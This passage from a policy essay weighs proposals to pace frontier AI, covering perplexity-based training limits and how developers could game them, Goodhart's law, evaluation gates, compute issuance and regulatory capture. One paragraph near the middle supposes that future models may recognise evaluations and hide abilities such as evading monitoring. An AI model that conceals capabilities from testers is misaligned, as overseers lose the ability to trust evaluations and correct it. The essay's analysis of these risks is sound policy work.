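His first objection is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. ifeng Tech's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures he uses:

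| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit between the last two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit just above GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's progress during that time. OpenAI had little test data, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain, but this objection holds unless reinforcement learning accounts for very little of the progress.

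In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compares open-weight reasoning models that have the same perplexity but came out at different times, to estimate how much progress such a limit would miss. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Scores for all the leading models have risen by about 14 points a year, so if the same ratio held for them, a perplexity limit would still allow about 7 points a year. Ivanov is not sure that the result would carry over, particularly once developers had a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

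Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the score look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

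Honest developers can also get scores that are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's log-probabilities add up to −120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the first gets a log-perplexity of 1.00 and the second gets a better score of 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily create a shared test.

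A good average can also hide a serious mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, a highly confident model will probably get some inputs wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. For example, if a model gives the correct answer only a 1 per cent chance at one crucial point in a 10,000-token text, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.0005. Perplexity is therefore a better measure of general progress than of a particular model's safety.

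Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the company also points out that developers could use the time to find better training methods. The limit might then slow AI progress while making each step more dangerous.

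### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed a similar problem with monetary targets. He observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. British data from the 1960s had seemed to show a stable link between interest rates, incomes and the quantity of money. After the authorities began to rely on this link in 1971, one broad measure of money grew much faster than the link implied.

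Another British policy shows how people get round a target. From the end of 1973, under a scheme called the corset, the Bank of England sometimes penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. Companies could still borrow by issuing short-term bills that a bank guaranteed and other investors held, and this borrowing did not count towards the bank's limit. When the government ended the scheme in 1980, much of this borrowing returned to the banks and the measured money supply jumped.

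Perplexity has tracked progress in pre-training while developers wanted it as low as possible. A limit on how low it could go would reward them for keeping it high. They could hide a model's ability, as in the example of the letter Z, though auditors might catch this. They could also improve the model through reinforcement learning without breaking any rule, much as British companies turned to bills.

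Goodhart's law gives reason to expect that companies would partly get around a limit, but if Ivanov's estimate held, the limit would still halve the rate of progress. Larsen and colleagues favour trying a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during the freeze and use them all at once when it ended. They would therefore limit research on pre-training algorithms too, which would require much closer supervision than a limit on finished models.

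Kaplan suggests tracking three measures besides perplexity: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder for a developer to get around than one. But if officials could weigh the measures against each other, they would regain most of the discretion that Simons wanted to remove. A stricter rule would stop a model that crossed the limit on any one measure.

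That rule would still need a reliable test for each. AI adds a difficulty that Goodhart didn't face, because the model may change its behaviour in response to the test. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them. A model that can evade monitoring might therefore also be able to hide that ability when tested for it.

### What could a rule settle?

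A fixed rule seems most useful for the gate's procedure. The law could state which models must go through the gate, which tests they take, how long the evaluators have and what happens if the evaluators miss the deadline. It could also require the gatekeeper to stop any model that fails a specified test, however valuable it is to the economy. Simons worried about officials who kept changing their minds, and this kind of rule would at least stop them from quietly lowering the standard for a favoured company.

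A fixed rule cannot easily replace judgement about dangers that nobody has yet learned to test for, so the gatekeeper would need some power to hold back a model that had passed every required test. The law could require the gatekeeper to publish its reason and face a quick appeal. It could also limit the hold to, say, 30 days unless a court approved an extension.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may go ahead if the test isn't done by the deadline. For a model above a high capability limit, waiting seems safer, because a delay costs the developer some revenue while an early release could irreversibly spread dangerous weights. But automatic waiting would let a hostile official block a model by doing nothing, so the developer would need the right to ask a court to order the test.

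A simple numerical rule would be harder to apply to the compute issuer. If Congress fixed the supply at 100 units a quarter, everyone could verify the limit, but more efficient training would soon let developers do much more with those units than Congress had intended. Similarly, a fixed supply of dollars can fund more purchases when people spend them faster.

### One issuer, one point of control

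A few companies already own most of the world's AI compute. A national issuer would gain power over nearly all the frontier compute in its country, which could easily be worse than the private concentration it replaced.

Auctioning units would prevent the issuer from choosing its friends as buyers, but the issuer could still favour them in other ways. In the earlier example, Allocators A, B and C held 40, 35 and 25 units. If the issuer capped holdings at 30 units, A would lose ten, B would lose five and C would lose none. The cap could be an honest attempt to protect competition or a way to punish A. The issuer could also favour one chip designer by changing how many of that designer's chips counted as a unit.

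Keeping the issuer and the gate in separate agencies would help only if different people controlled them. A president who could remove the heads of both could threaten a company's compute and its next release at once. The government would also buy AI, including for the military and police, so it could gain from restricting everyone else. These risks are the best argument for something like Kumhof's fourth power, or for putting at least one of the two bodies outside the president's control. Thomas would protect the board of a FINRA-style body by letting only the board remove its members.

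OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A common capability limit might also help, since followers could catch up while the leader waited, but a leader with better unused algorithms could pull ahead again as soon as the limit rose. An auction of scarce compute could concentrate power if the richest companies bought most of it, though a cap on each buyer's units would restrain them.

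### Would the industry capture its gate?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Karpf accuses Amodei of proposing rules that would all benefit Anthropic by making competitors adopt practices it already follows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before.

A rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good rule, since a careful company should find safety requirements easier to meet than a careless one. The rule's details are better evidence of capture. Anthropic's revenue and spending conditions would exempt small startups, which is evidence against capture. But if testing and audits cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and only about 0.04 per cent for Anthropic at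 its rate of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The gate could therefore still protect the largest developers from competition from the next-largest.

Amodei's positions on state law and liability also fit poorly with the charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should generally remain free to pass stronger safety laws, and that complying with regulation should not be enough to shield a company from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want the opposite. OpenAI's blueprint would stop states from regulating the same frontier risks, although it also rejects blanket protection from liability.

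Karpf also objects that Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself. But by the end of November, Amodei was warning against relying on self-regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may make binding legislation more likely, though President Trump could still veto it.

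A FINRA-style body is more exposed to capture because the industry helps to run it. FINRA's own board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. If two public members sided with a united industry, the industry would win by 12 votes to 10. Thomas would give independent members a majority of only two or three, which is weak protection when those members might hope for a job at an AI company. The supervising agency could also impose its own rules, which is a second check unless the industry has captured the agency too.

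Thomas would also have the agency decide which companies the body covers, because existing members could otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves. The choice of evaluators needs similar protection. Under both OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework, developers hire at least some of the outsiders who check them, which gives those outsiders a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. A levy on compute could pay the evaluators instead, and the gate could assign them, so that developers could not choose or dismiss their own.
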